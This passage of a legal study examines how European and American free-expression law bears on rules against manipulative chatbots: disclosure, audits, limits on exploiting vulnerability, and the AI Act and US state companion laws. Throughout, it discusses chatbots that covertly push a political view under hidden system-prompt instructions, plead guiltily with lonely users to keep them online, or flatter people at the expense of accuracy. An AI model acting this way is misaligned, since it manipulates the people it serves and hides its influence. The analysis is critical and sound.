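A court that accepts a duty to protect users from manipulative chatbots still cannot fault a state for failing to pass a rule that would breach freedom of expression. In Osman, the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must protect people by means that respect the Convention's other guarantees, and lawmakers face the same limit. The voter whose assistant has a hidden instruction to argue against basic income must therefore ask for a rule that would withstand a free-expression challenge from the company, or from users who like the assistant as it is.

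### Bans and labels in Strasbourg

Article 10 also protects people who receive information, so users can complain when a state cuts off a service. In Cengiz and Others v. Turkey (2015), three law lecturers challenged a Turkish court's order blocking all of YouTube over a handful of videos, and won because no Turkish law allowed a court to block an entire site. The lonely man could bring a similar complaint if a government blocked his companion app.

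A label can breach Article 10 too. Neringa Macatė wrote a book of fairy tales for Lithuanian children, including two about same-sex couples. The university that published it stopped distributing it for a year, then resumed with a label warning that it could harm readers under 14. In Macatė v. Lithuania (2023), the judges unanimously found a breach, because the suspension and the label aimed to keep children from seeing same-sex relationships presented as equal to others.

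In Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom (2013), the judges upheld a much wider restriction by nine votes to eight. British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio all year round and treats campaign groups as political, so it blocked the group's television advertisement showing a caged girl and then a caged chimpanzee. Parliament had studied the alternatives at length, and British courts had examined whether the ban was necessary. The majority accepted that the ban kept rich groups from buying influence over a uniquely powerful medium, and that case-by-case exceptions would lead to disputes and arbitrary decisions. The group could still campaign in print, online and in broadcast discussions.

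The British ban applied to every opinion, and no official had to decide whether an advertisement was misleading. A legislator could copy both features in a rule on political chatbots. But the majority also thought that information online lacks "the same synchronicity or impact" as broadcasting, and a chatbot company would cite that against such a rule. The voter could point to newer experiments in which chatbots persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. Even so, a ban on all political conversation with chatbots would go much further than the British one, because it would stop people from getting answers to their own questions.

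Kobaliya and Others v. Russia (2024) shows how a disclosure rule can fail. Russia made media outlets, campaign groups and individuals register as "foreign agents" and attach a notice to everything they published, including posts on their own social media accounts. The government defended this as transparency, but officials did not have to show that a foreign sponsor had influenced anything the applicants wrote. Receiving some foreign money was enough, and later so was a vaguely defined "foreign influence". The Court found the label stigmatising and misleading, and held that Russia had breached the applicants' freedom of expression and association and their right to private life. In Bradshaw the Court had warned of a fine line between tackling disinformation and censorship, and the Russian rule was clearly censorship.

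The notice the voter wants resembles the Russian one in that both tell an audience who is behind a message. But hers would state a specific fact that an inspector could check in the company's records, such as "this assistant has a standing instruction to argue against basic income". A rule requiring every chatbot to describe itself as "potentially manipulative" would be closer to Russia's.

### The Council of Europe's guidance on generative AI

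The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), drafted by a committee of experts, is the fullest attempt to apply Article 10 to generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

In a section on agency and opinion formation, the drafters describe "latent persuasion", in which design choices lead users to adopt views without noticing. A common example is training a chatbot to please people at the expense of accuracy. The drafters also worry that lasting relationships with chatbots could expose someone to selected information over months, and that heavy users could lose some of their ability to form opinions. They treat these effects as threats to the freedom to hold opinions. On that view, a rule against manipulation both protects and restricts rights under Article 10, and a court would have to balance two claims under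 the same article.

The Note also warns that a company's filters and guardrails, the controls that stop a chatbot from producing certain content, can become "undue influence, manipulation or, in the worst case, censorship". It says that before introducing safeguards, states should assess whether they would restrict expression too much. Like the ministers' 2019 declaration, it does not define where persuasion becomes manipulation. It also largely excludes privacy and children's rights, so it offers little to the suicidal teenager's family.

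Whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression is still open, in the drafters' view. They suggest considering four things:

- whether a person directed the expression or a system produced it automatically;
- how the company designed the system, and why;
- the substance of what the expression conveys, given that the output draws on the user's prompt and on earlier human work;
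- how far the output reflects, transforms or departs from what the user intended.

A woman who asks a chatbot to polish her letter to a newspaper does well on all four criteria. The hidden argument does badly as the voter's own expression, because she asked about her taxes and the company added the argument for its own reasons. But the criteria seem designed for people who express themselves with a machine's help, and they give less guidance on whether the argument is the company's expression, as its lawyers would claim.

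The Note carries less political weight than its origin suggests. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2025) records that a steering committee on media adopted it in December 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026), the governments' representatives then only "took note" of it. On the same day they adopted a recommendation on online safety, which calls for independent oversight of how platforms design their interfaces and algorithms. The recommendation is not binding either, but governments have endorsed it. It covers platforms that host users' content, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. A claimant can cite the Note as careful expert analysis, but not as a position that European governments share.

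### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits laws that protect users. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, known as strict scrutiny. A company is therefore in a much stronger position to challenge such a law if a court accepts that its chatbot's output is protected speech.

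A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida declined to accept that argument in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company and Google, alleging among other things that the app was a defective product. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News, the company's lawyers cited earlier lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that the medium made no difference.

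The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, the Free Speech Center reports. But according to Reason, the company first had to convince her that the words were protected speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage". She left the question open for later in the case, so the order does not establish that chatbot output is unprotected.

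In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman calls it clearly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, and thinks the judge should have asked whose speech they were. Character AI had avoided that question by relying on its users' rights. Claiming the words as its own could have hurt it in a later defamation suit.

In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged the court to allow an immediate appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court had ruled on the question. The order does not bind other judges, but it shows that a company cannot count on having such a claim dismissed at the outset.

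Judge Conway found some support in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views. Justice Barrett, writing alone, wondered whether this still holds if a platform's owners let an AI model decide which posts are hateful, since perhaps no human being has then made an expressive choice.

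Barrett's question makes the company's claim to be a speaker stronger for the political slant than for the emotional pressure, which is awkward for the voter. Someone at the company chose the opinion about basic income and wrote the instruction, so the slant is probably the most clearly human part of the chatbot's output. The plea that keeps the lonely man online may have emerged from training that rewarded longer conversations, without anyone choosing its message. Moody also rules out a remedy that might be available in Germany, where lawmakers must ensure a range of opinions in broadcasting. An American state that ordered assistants to give balanced answers on welfare would be doing much what the majority condemned.

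In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The government feared that China would collect Americans' data and secretly shape what they saw. The justices relied only on the concern about data collection and did not address covert influence. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the outcome, observed that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

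### Talk therapy and the ban on taking sides

The 2026 decision most likely to affect American states' new laws on companion chatbots is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, which concerned a human counsellor. Kaley Chiles, who uses only conversation in counselling, challenged a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law allowed them to support a minor who was exploring an identity or undergoing gender transition. By eight votes to one, the justices held that the law, as applied to Chiles, discriminated between viewpoints, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it far more strictly.

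Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, which is conduct. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, replied that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by renaming it. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot law labelled "product safety" if the law depended on what the chatbot wrote. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* criticises the ruling as the first to apply strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy.

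The majority left some room for regulation. Courts are less strict when a law makes businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, or when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The justices are also less worried about malpractice suits, because the patient must prove that a breach of duty injured him, which leaves professionals room to speak. On that reasoning, a state might protect users more safely by letting families like the Garcias sue for proven harm than by banning specific sentences. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law which restricts content without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question".

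Even a rule against encouraging suicide is hard to reconcile with freedom of expression, because it allows a chatbot to argue against suicide but not for it. Minnesota prosecuted William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court struck down the parts of the law that banned "advising" or "encouraging" suicide, but upheld the ban on "assisting" it. The remaining ban could cover a chatbot that explained to a teenager how to kill himself, but probably not one that only told him nobody else understood him.

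### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Governments manipulate people too, and critics argue that officials with the power to define manipulation will use that power against their opponents. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Cheong gives the example of ERNIE, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, which according to media reports avoids criticising Chinese policies but readily criticises other countries. Democratic governments can also be tempted to control what AI says. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only AI models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of bias. Gorsuch pointed out in Chiles that in 1952 American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's reasoning, a state at that time could have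 barred counsellors from reassuring gay patients.

This objection is convincing against any rule that lets officials judge opinions, but weaker against one that requires them to check a fact, such as whether a company has given its assistant a political instruction without telling users. A legislature can also apply the rule to the government's own chatbots, put an independent body in charge of enforcement and let companies appeal to a court. Even with these precautions, a hostile regulator could inspect only the companies it dislikes, but it would find it much harder to punish a company that had nothing to disclose.

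### Adults who choose their chatbots

The lonely man knows that his companion is software, and he may reasonably resent a state that forbids it from telling him how much it will miss him. Five of the dissenting judges in Animal Defenders wrote that well-intentioned paternalism does not help a robust democracy. Protection can also hurt the people it is for. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users described grief, and moderators of a large user forum posted links to suicide helplines.

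The best reply is that the man chose a companion but not the sales tactic, which nobody had told him about. A rule that bans undisclosed tactics but lets an informed adult switch them on would respect his choice better than the present arrangement does. Gorsuch criticized Colorado's law because clients could not consent to the therapy. The reply fails if the man reads a clear explanation, turns the pleading back on and goes to bed late every night. The state would then be justified in overriding him only if there were a real danger to his health or a sign that he could no longer decide for himself.

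The objection has little force for a fourteen-year-old, since the law already treats children as less able to consent. But a rule for children can still burden adults if it makes everyone prove their age. Goldman argued that the First Amendment barred any requirement that companies check users' ages online. A month later, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. The Court relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from minors, so the ruling did not settle whether a state may require age checks for AI companions that discuss homework and loneliness.

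### A right to hear persuasive machines

Although a chatbot has no rights, restricting what it says can burden the rights of its audience. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Foreign governments could not invoke the First Amendment, but the law burdened the addressees' rights. A user could likewise argue that she wants the most persuasive case against basic income a machine can make, and that the state should not weaken it.

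She should win that argument. The experiments suggest that chatbots persuade largely by supplying many claims, so a state that capped how convincing they could be would be limiting the reasons people hear. But her right to hear the case against basic income does not give the company a right to conceal that it has instructed her assistant to make it. Disclosure helps her judge what she hears without taking anything away from her. The bookshop experiment, in which labels barely reduced sales, suggests that the company would lose little influence by disclosing its instructions.

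### Rules about content and rules about design

A content rule restricts what a chatbot may express, while a design rule restricts how the company builds and runs it. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in Garcia when she let the product claims proceed only so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because design is part of a developer's expression and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He has a point about the lonely man's chatbot, since an inspector has to read its words to know that they are a plea. But she does not need to consider its opinions on any subject. A rule that applies whatever opinion the chatbot expresses avoids the defect in Colorado's law, whether or not a judge calls it a design rule.

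Disclosure rules have the best prospects. In Europe, they should survive if the required notice is relevant and accurate, which Russia's label was not. In the United States, a notice about a company's instructions to its AI would be factual, but the company could argue that a political instruction is not commercial speech. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024) and blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to reveal that an instruction exists would be easier to defend than a duty to explain the company's views on controversial topics.

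Courts strike down limits on exploiting vulnerability when lawmakers define the harm by subject matter. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed at most a weak correlation between games and aggression. In 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block another California law, which bans giving children "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent. It did block a section that hid like counts from children by default, which it treated as a restriction on particular content. A ban on chatbots pleading with children who say goodbye falls between these examples. It would probably survive in Europe, especially since states there have more freedom to restrict commercial messages than political ones.

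Whether a mandatory audit is compatible with freedom of expression depends on what the auditor has to measure. California required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this probably breached the First Amendment, because it made companies act as censors for the state. An audit that counted how often a chatbot pleaded with users to stay, or checked for undisclosed instructions, would not require anyone to judge which ideas harm children.

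User control raises the fewest problems, provided the user is really in control. In Rowan v. Post Office Department (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail they found sexually provocative. The householder made the decision, whereas in Lamont the government had decided which mail people had to request. The lonely man could have a switch that turns off the chatbot's pleas, or the right to take his chat history to another service, which the Council of Europe's experts also suggest. Moving his history would make it easier to leave without changing what the chatbot writes.

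| Kind of rule | Version that survived or probably would | Version that failed | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The UK's ban on paid political broadcasts | Colorado's ban, as applied to talk therapy | The UK treated all opinions alike |
| Disclosure | A notice of a standing political instruction | Russia's "foreign agent" label | An accurate, specific fact |
| Limits on exploiting vulnerability | A ban on pleading with children who say goodbye | California's ban on selling violent games to minors | Targeting a technique, not a subject |
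| Audits | Counting pleas and undisclosed instructions | California's assessments of harmful content | No judgment about ideas |
| User control | Letting householders stop unwanted mail | Making people request communist mail | The user decides, not the state |

### Free expression as a reason for doing nothing

A European government facing a complaint may argue that it did not regulate chatbots out of respect for Article 10. Finland made a similar argument in K.U. and lost because it had no law reconciling free expression with the child's protection. A government that had consulted companies and users, examined several rules and chosen a modest one would have a strong defence, since the British government won Animal Defenders largely because it had done that kind of work well. Without any such work, a government would have to explain how freedom of expression prevented it from requiring a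 notice about hidden instructions, or from letting a lonely man take his chat history elsewhere.

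## Turning a state's duty into rules for AI developers

If the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a country had failed to protect the lonely man from his companion chatbot, the company would have no obligations under the judgment. The chatbot could keep pleading with him every night until the state made the company stop. A state can do that by passing a law, supervising companies or letting people sue them, or through judges who interpret existing private law in the light of human rights.

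### From the state to the company

A legislator has to decide whom a rule binds, what they must do and what happens if they don't. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent shows how specific such a rule can be. The preamble to the amending regulation lists safeguards a company could use, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely. A rule against AI systems pleading with users who say goodbye could follow the same pattern.

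Supervisors then have to check that developers comply, and they don't always need an AI law to do so. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the Replika companion app €5 million because it had no proper legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. But a data protection authority can only act on data protection breaches, and an app's plea to a user may not be a breach if it uses no personal data.

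Private lawsuits are a second check, which works even if the regulator is understaffed or too close to the industry. They are not always enough, as X and Y v. the Netherlands showed.

Judges can also act without any new statute. In the Lüth case of 1958, a Hamburg official had called for a boycott of a film whose director had made Nazi propaganda, and film companies won an injunction against him under a civil code clause about harm done contrary to good morals. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned the injunction because civil courts must interpret such open-ended clauses in light of basic rights. A German court could use the same method today to decide that selling the lonely man a €15 plan by playing on his guilt offends good morals, and that the contract is void.

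The European Court expects national judges to do something similar. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), a private company had read an employee's messages to his brother and fiancée, then dismissed him for using the internet at work. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. By eleven votes to six, the Court found that Romania had breached Article 8 because its judges had not checked, for example, whether the company had warned him in advance or could have used a less intrusive method. If the lonely man sued the company and lost, he could complain in Strasbourg that the national judges never asked comparable questions about the plea.

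### What Delfi and Sanchez allow

In two Grand Chamber judgments that some writers cite as proof that states must hold online companies responsible for harmful content, the Court decided only that the state was allowed to impose liability. In both cases, the person or company that had been held liable brought the complaint.

In January 2006, Delfi, one of Estonia's largest news sites, published an article about a ferry company. It drew 185 comments, about twenty of which threatened or insulted a member of the company's board. His lawyers asked for their removal about six weeks later, and Delfi deleted them the same day, but Estonian courts still ordered it to pay him about €320. In Delfi v. Estonia (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found, by fifteen votes to two, no breach of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The court stressed that Delfi was a professional publisher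 that invited comments for profit, that the comments were clearly unlawful and that the sum was small. It limited the ruling to news portals, excluding forums and social networks where the provider offers no content of its own.

Julien Sanchez, a French politician, was standing for parliament when other people posted hateful remarks about Muslims under a post on his public Facebook page. He left some of them up, and a court fined him €4,000, reduced to €3,000 on appeal. In Sanchez v. France (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction by thirteen votes to four, partly because a politician should know how such remarks spread during a campaign.

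Two less famous cases show that a state has some choice, within limits, about whether to hold websites liable for users' comments. In MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary (2016), Hungary breached Article 10 by holding websites liable for comments that were vulgar but contained no threats or hate speech. In Høiness v. Norway (2019), a lawyer complained that Norwegian courts had refused to hold a forum's owner liable for anonymous sexual remarks about her. She lost because the courts had properly weighed her rights against the forum's, so a state does not always have to impose the kind of liability that Delfi allows.

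A company is more closely linked to its chatbot's words than the defendants were to the comments in either Grand Chamber case. Strangers wrote the comments on Delfi's site, whereas a companion chatbot's plea comes from the company's own product. A state that holds AI companies liable for unlawful output therefore probably wouldn't breach Article 10. However, the judges relied heavily on the fact that the comments were clearly unlawful, and arguing against basic income is lawful everywhere in Europe. The two judgments would help a state that wanted to punish a company whose chatbot urged a teenager to kill himself, but they offer almost no support for protecting the voter from a chatbot that argues against basic income.

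### Rights that bind companies directly

Courts occasionally apply a constitutional right to a private party without waiting for a statute, which lawyers call direct horizontal effect. Vera Egenberger, who belonged to no church, applied in 2012 for a job with a German Protestant charity. The advertisement asked for church membership, and she was not interviewed. In Egenberger (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter is enough on its own to give people a right they can use against a private employer. If German law conflicted with that ban, the German courts had to set the law aside.

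Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded her nearly €4,000, but in 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that decision for giving too little weight to the church's autonomy.

The voter or the lonely man would have to persuade the Court of Justice to treat the right to mental integrity in Article 3 of the Charter in the same way. Its wording helps, since "everyone" has the right and the text does not make it depend on national law. The company would cite Association de médiation sociale (2014), in which the Court refused to apply the Charter's right of workers to consultation directly because that right takes full effect only once legislation fills in the details. A right not to be manipulated seems to need many such details too. No known judgment has applied Article 3 between private parties.

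Some constitutions more readily let people enforce their rights against private parties. South Africa's Bill of Rights binds private persons and companies where the nature of the right allows it, and Ireland's courts have awarded damages since 1973 against private parties who violate constitutional rights. In Kaushal Kishor, most of the Indian Supreme Court judges who heard the case accepted that people can enforce free speech and personal liberty against private parties. Girardi's victory over Emotiv in Chile is another example.

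Direct effect lets a claimant go to court sooner, but it would leave developers unsure how to comply. The phrase "mental integrity" is too vague to guide a chatbot's training, so developers would first learn what it requires when a court ruled against one of them.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), which opened for signature that September, is the first binding international treaty on AI and comes closer than any other treaty to addressing the voter's problem. Article 5 covers people's ability to form opinions freely, and Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, including, where appropriate, testing before first use. States can decide whether to ban a use of AI,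 but a state that never assessed the need for a ban would be in breach.

The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working for them, so they cover a ministry's AI tutor even if a company runs it. For other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) obliges the state to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. The state may apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), those measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. A government could therefore answer the lonely man by pointing to an industry code of conduct.

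The drafters explain that they referred to autonomy because of AI's capacity for "imitation and manipulation", and they warn against giving AI systems human traits in a way that interferes with human dignity. But they state that Article 5 does not change existing standards on free expression, including those on political advertising, and that no provision creates new human rights obligations.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the treaty's published drafts and found that the protection had shrunk. The first drafts covered AI activities by both public and private actors, gave individuals rights such as the right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, and let national authorities ban systems. These provisions all disappeared during 2023. The revised draft of January 2023 also described human dignity as including the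 ability to reach informed decisions free from undue influence and manipulation. The final Article 7 omits this wording, which would have been the most useful in the treaty for a claim about cognitive autonomy.

Nobody outside the negotiations can say exactly why, because the states' positions are confidential. Civil society groups blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text. Stoyanova sees some value in the result because she thinks Article 3(1)(b) still puts a positive obligation on states to regulate private actors, and the European Court often uses other treaties to interpret the Convention. The lonely man cannot sue under the AI treaty itself, but his lawyer could therefore cite its Article 7 in Strasbourg as a guide to what Article 8 of the Convention requires.

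He could not cite the treaty as law in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect at least three months later. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and no other ratification in October 2026. Even if four more countries had ratified in December, the treaty would not have taken effect before April 2027.

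Some websites misreport the treaty's status. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) includes a later update stating that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The UK and Norway have only signed it, and France is not among the signatories. A lawyer should check the Council of Europe Treaty Office's list before citing the treaty in court.

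In their declarations, Norway says it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply them to companies through the AI Act and possibly other EU law, so the treaty is unlikely to fill gaps in the AI Act for people in the EU. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had foreseen part of this problem. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, it criticised the unequal treatment of public and private actors and urged every state to apply the principles fully to companies when ratifying.

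### What the AI Act requires beyond its bans

The AI Act binds companies directly. Apart from the ban on some manipulative systems, its most visible rule for chatbots is Article 50, which requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Union kept the starting date of 2 August 2026 for these rules when it postponed other parts of the Act, but it gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marking.

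None of this helps the voter or the lonely man, because both know they are talking to software. Article 50 makes the company disclose that the assistant is an AI, but the voter needs to know what the company has told it to do.

Another EU law, the regulation on political advertising, comes closer. Since October 2025 it has required a label with the sponsor's name on messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative process. The label would probably be compulsory if a campaign group paid the company to argue against a basic income bill, but the regulation probably would not apply if the company acted on its owner's convictions and no vote or bill was pending or expected.

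The AI Act also classes as high-risk any system "intended" to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election. The developer of such a system would have to manage its risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, saying that the technical standards were late and national supervision was not ready. A general assistant given one political instruction may still fall outside the category, because the company will say that it intended the product for everyday tasks such as recipes and taxes.

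The duties for the most capable models are more promising. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

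The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. Signatories must always examine four named risks, including "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among important decision-makers. Conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence are a particular concern. Signatories must test for this risk, decide in advance how much of it they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report, including the model's system prompt, before release.

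A European regulator may already receive the document that would contain the line about basic income, but the line could easily escape the regulator's notice. The company could add it after submitting its report, and such a small change would probably not require a new report. Other businesses that build assistants on the model write their own prompts, which the AI Office doesn't see. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on manipulation. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can argue for its own way of complying.

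The bigger limit is that the Code addresses dangers to society as a whole, so it may never cover a chatbot that deprives each lonely user of an hour's sleep. Most companion apps also run on smaller models, or on models that somebody else trained. Testing methods already exist, so a legislator could require every companion app to undergo an audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues, at modest cost.

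### Platform law and consumer law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks that their services create for fundamental rights, elections, minors and users' mental well-being, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. They must also give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

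Lawmakers wrote the EU's Digital Services Act for services that carry other people's content, so it fits chatbots badly. If an assistant is built into a very large platform, the platform's duties cover it, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok. A stand-alone assistant is harder to classify. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, and the Commission began examining whether to treat it as a very large search engine. A companion app that neither searches the web nor shows users each other's posts is probably outside the Act, however many users it has. The Act's ban on manipulative interface design covers only online platforms, so it probably doesn't apply to the app either.

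Older consumer law may protect the lonely man better than any of the new digital laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. Unlike the AI Act's ban, the directive's ban does not require significant harm. The Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as a decision that the directive protects, so both the subscription and the extra hour online could count as such decisions. Since 2022, consumers have been entitled to individual remedies, such as compensation or ending the contract. But the directive covers only commercial practices, so it protects the voter only if someone is trying to sell her something.

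The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to close gaps in consumer law, including those on addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, which took about three years for the AI Act. In November 2025, Parliament also passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent. Neither the planned act nor the resolution yet gives the lonely man or the teenager anything he can enforce.

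### American laws on companion chatbots

Although American courts will not make a state regulate, American states have written the most specific rules on AI companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must have a published protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's suicide prevention office. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

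SB 243 would have required the operator to direct the fifteen-year-old to help when his app discussed his plan to end his life, but it would not have stopped the app from telling him that nobody else understood him. An earlier version of the bill also restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or similar dangers. Newsom feared it would amount to a ban on minors using such products.

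New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a protocol for users at risk of suicide and to remind users every three hours, adults as well as children, that the companion is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Utah addressed the sales problem in 2025 by requiring mental health chatbots to label advertisements and barring them from using what users confide to choose which ones to show. These rules are very close to what the lonely man needs, but they don't cover his app because it does not offer therapy.

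Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, comes closest to covering his complaint. Its list of manipulative techniques includes feigning loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. But the list wouldn't help him, because it protects minors and he is forty. All these laws must also survive free speech challenges. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court, although the order's plan for a single federal standard would leave child safety rules in place.

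### Five possible duties

| Duty | Laws that impose some of it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | AI Act, Article 50; EU rules on political advertising; California and New York companion laws | Notice of a company's own standing political or sales instructions |
| Test for manipulation | AI Act duties for the most capable models; Digital Services Act for very large platforms | Companion apps on smaller models; published results |
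| Protect minors | Digital Services Act for platforms; California's SB 243; data protection law | An EU rule on emotional pressure that needs no proof of significant harm |
| Give researchers access | Digital Services Act | Stand-alone chatbots |
| Compensate | EU consumer and product liability law; California's SB 243 | Any remedy for covert political influence |

Disclosure of standing instructions is the easiest gap to close, but a legislator would have to define carefully what must be disclosed. System prompts contain hundreds of harmless lines about tone and format, and some that protect security, so a duty to publish everything would make the line about basic income hard to find. A narrower duty could cover any instruction to favour a side on a political question, promote a product or encourage longer use.

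Access matters more than its place in the table suggests, because regulators and claimants can prove little without logs. Under the AI Act, the Commission may demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. Independent researchers have no such right, and testing a model does not show what it wrote to millions of users.

From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm caused by defective products. It covers products put on the market from that date, including software and AI. An injured person does not have to prove fault, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and medically recognised psychological harm is covered. A family whose child was harmed by a defective companion app would have a much stronger claim than before. The directive excludes purely financial losses such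 as the lonely man's €15 a month, so he must rely on consumer law. The voter's changed opinion does not count as damage under the directive. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, after governments and Parliament had failed to agree on it.

Horiuchi suggests a different way of assigning duties, based on what a system does with conclusions about a person's mind. Duties would begin when a company designs a conversation to draw out signs of a state such as loneliness. They would grow when the system labels someone lonely, and again when it uses the label to influence that person. Certain combinations of covert inference and manipulation would be presumed unlawful. The scheme would apply to adults, and it would cover a companion app that sent its most emotional pleas only to its loneliest customers. A company could avoid the heaviest duties by sending everyone the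 same plea. Horiuchi offers the scheme as a way of classifying cases and has not tested it in practice.

### Developers based abroad

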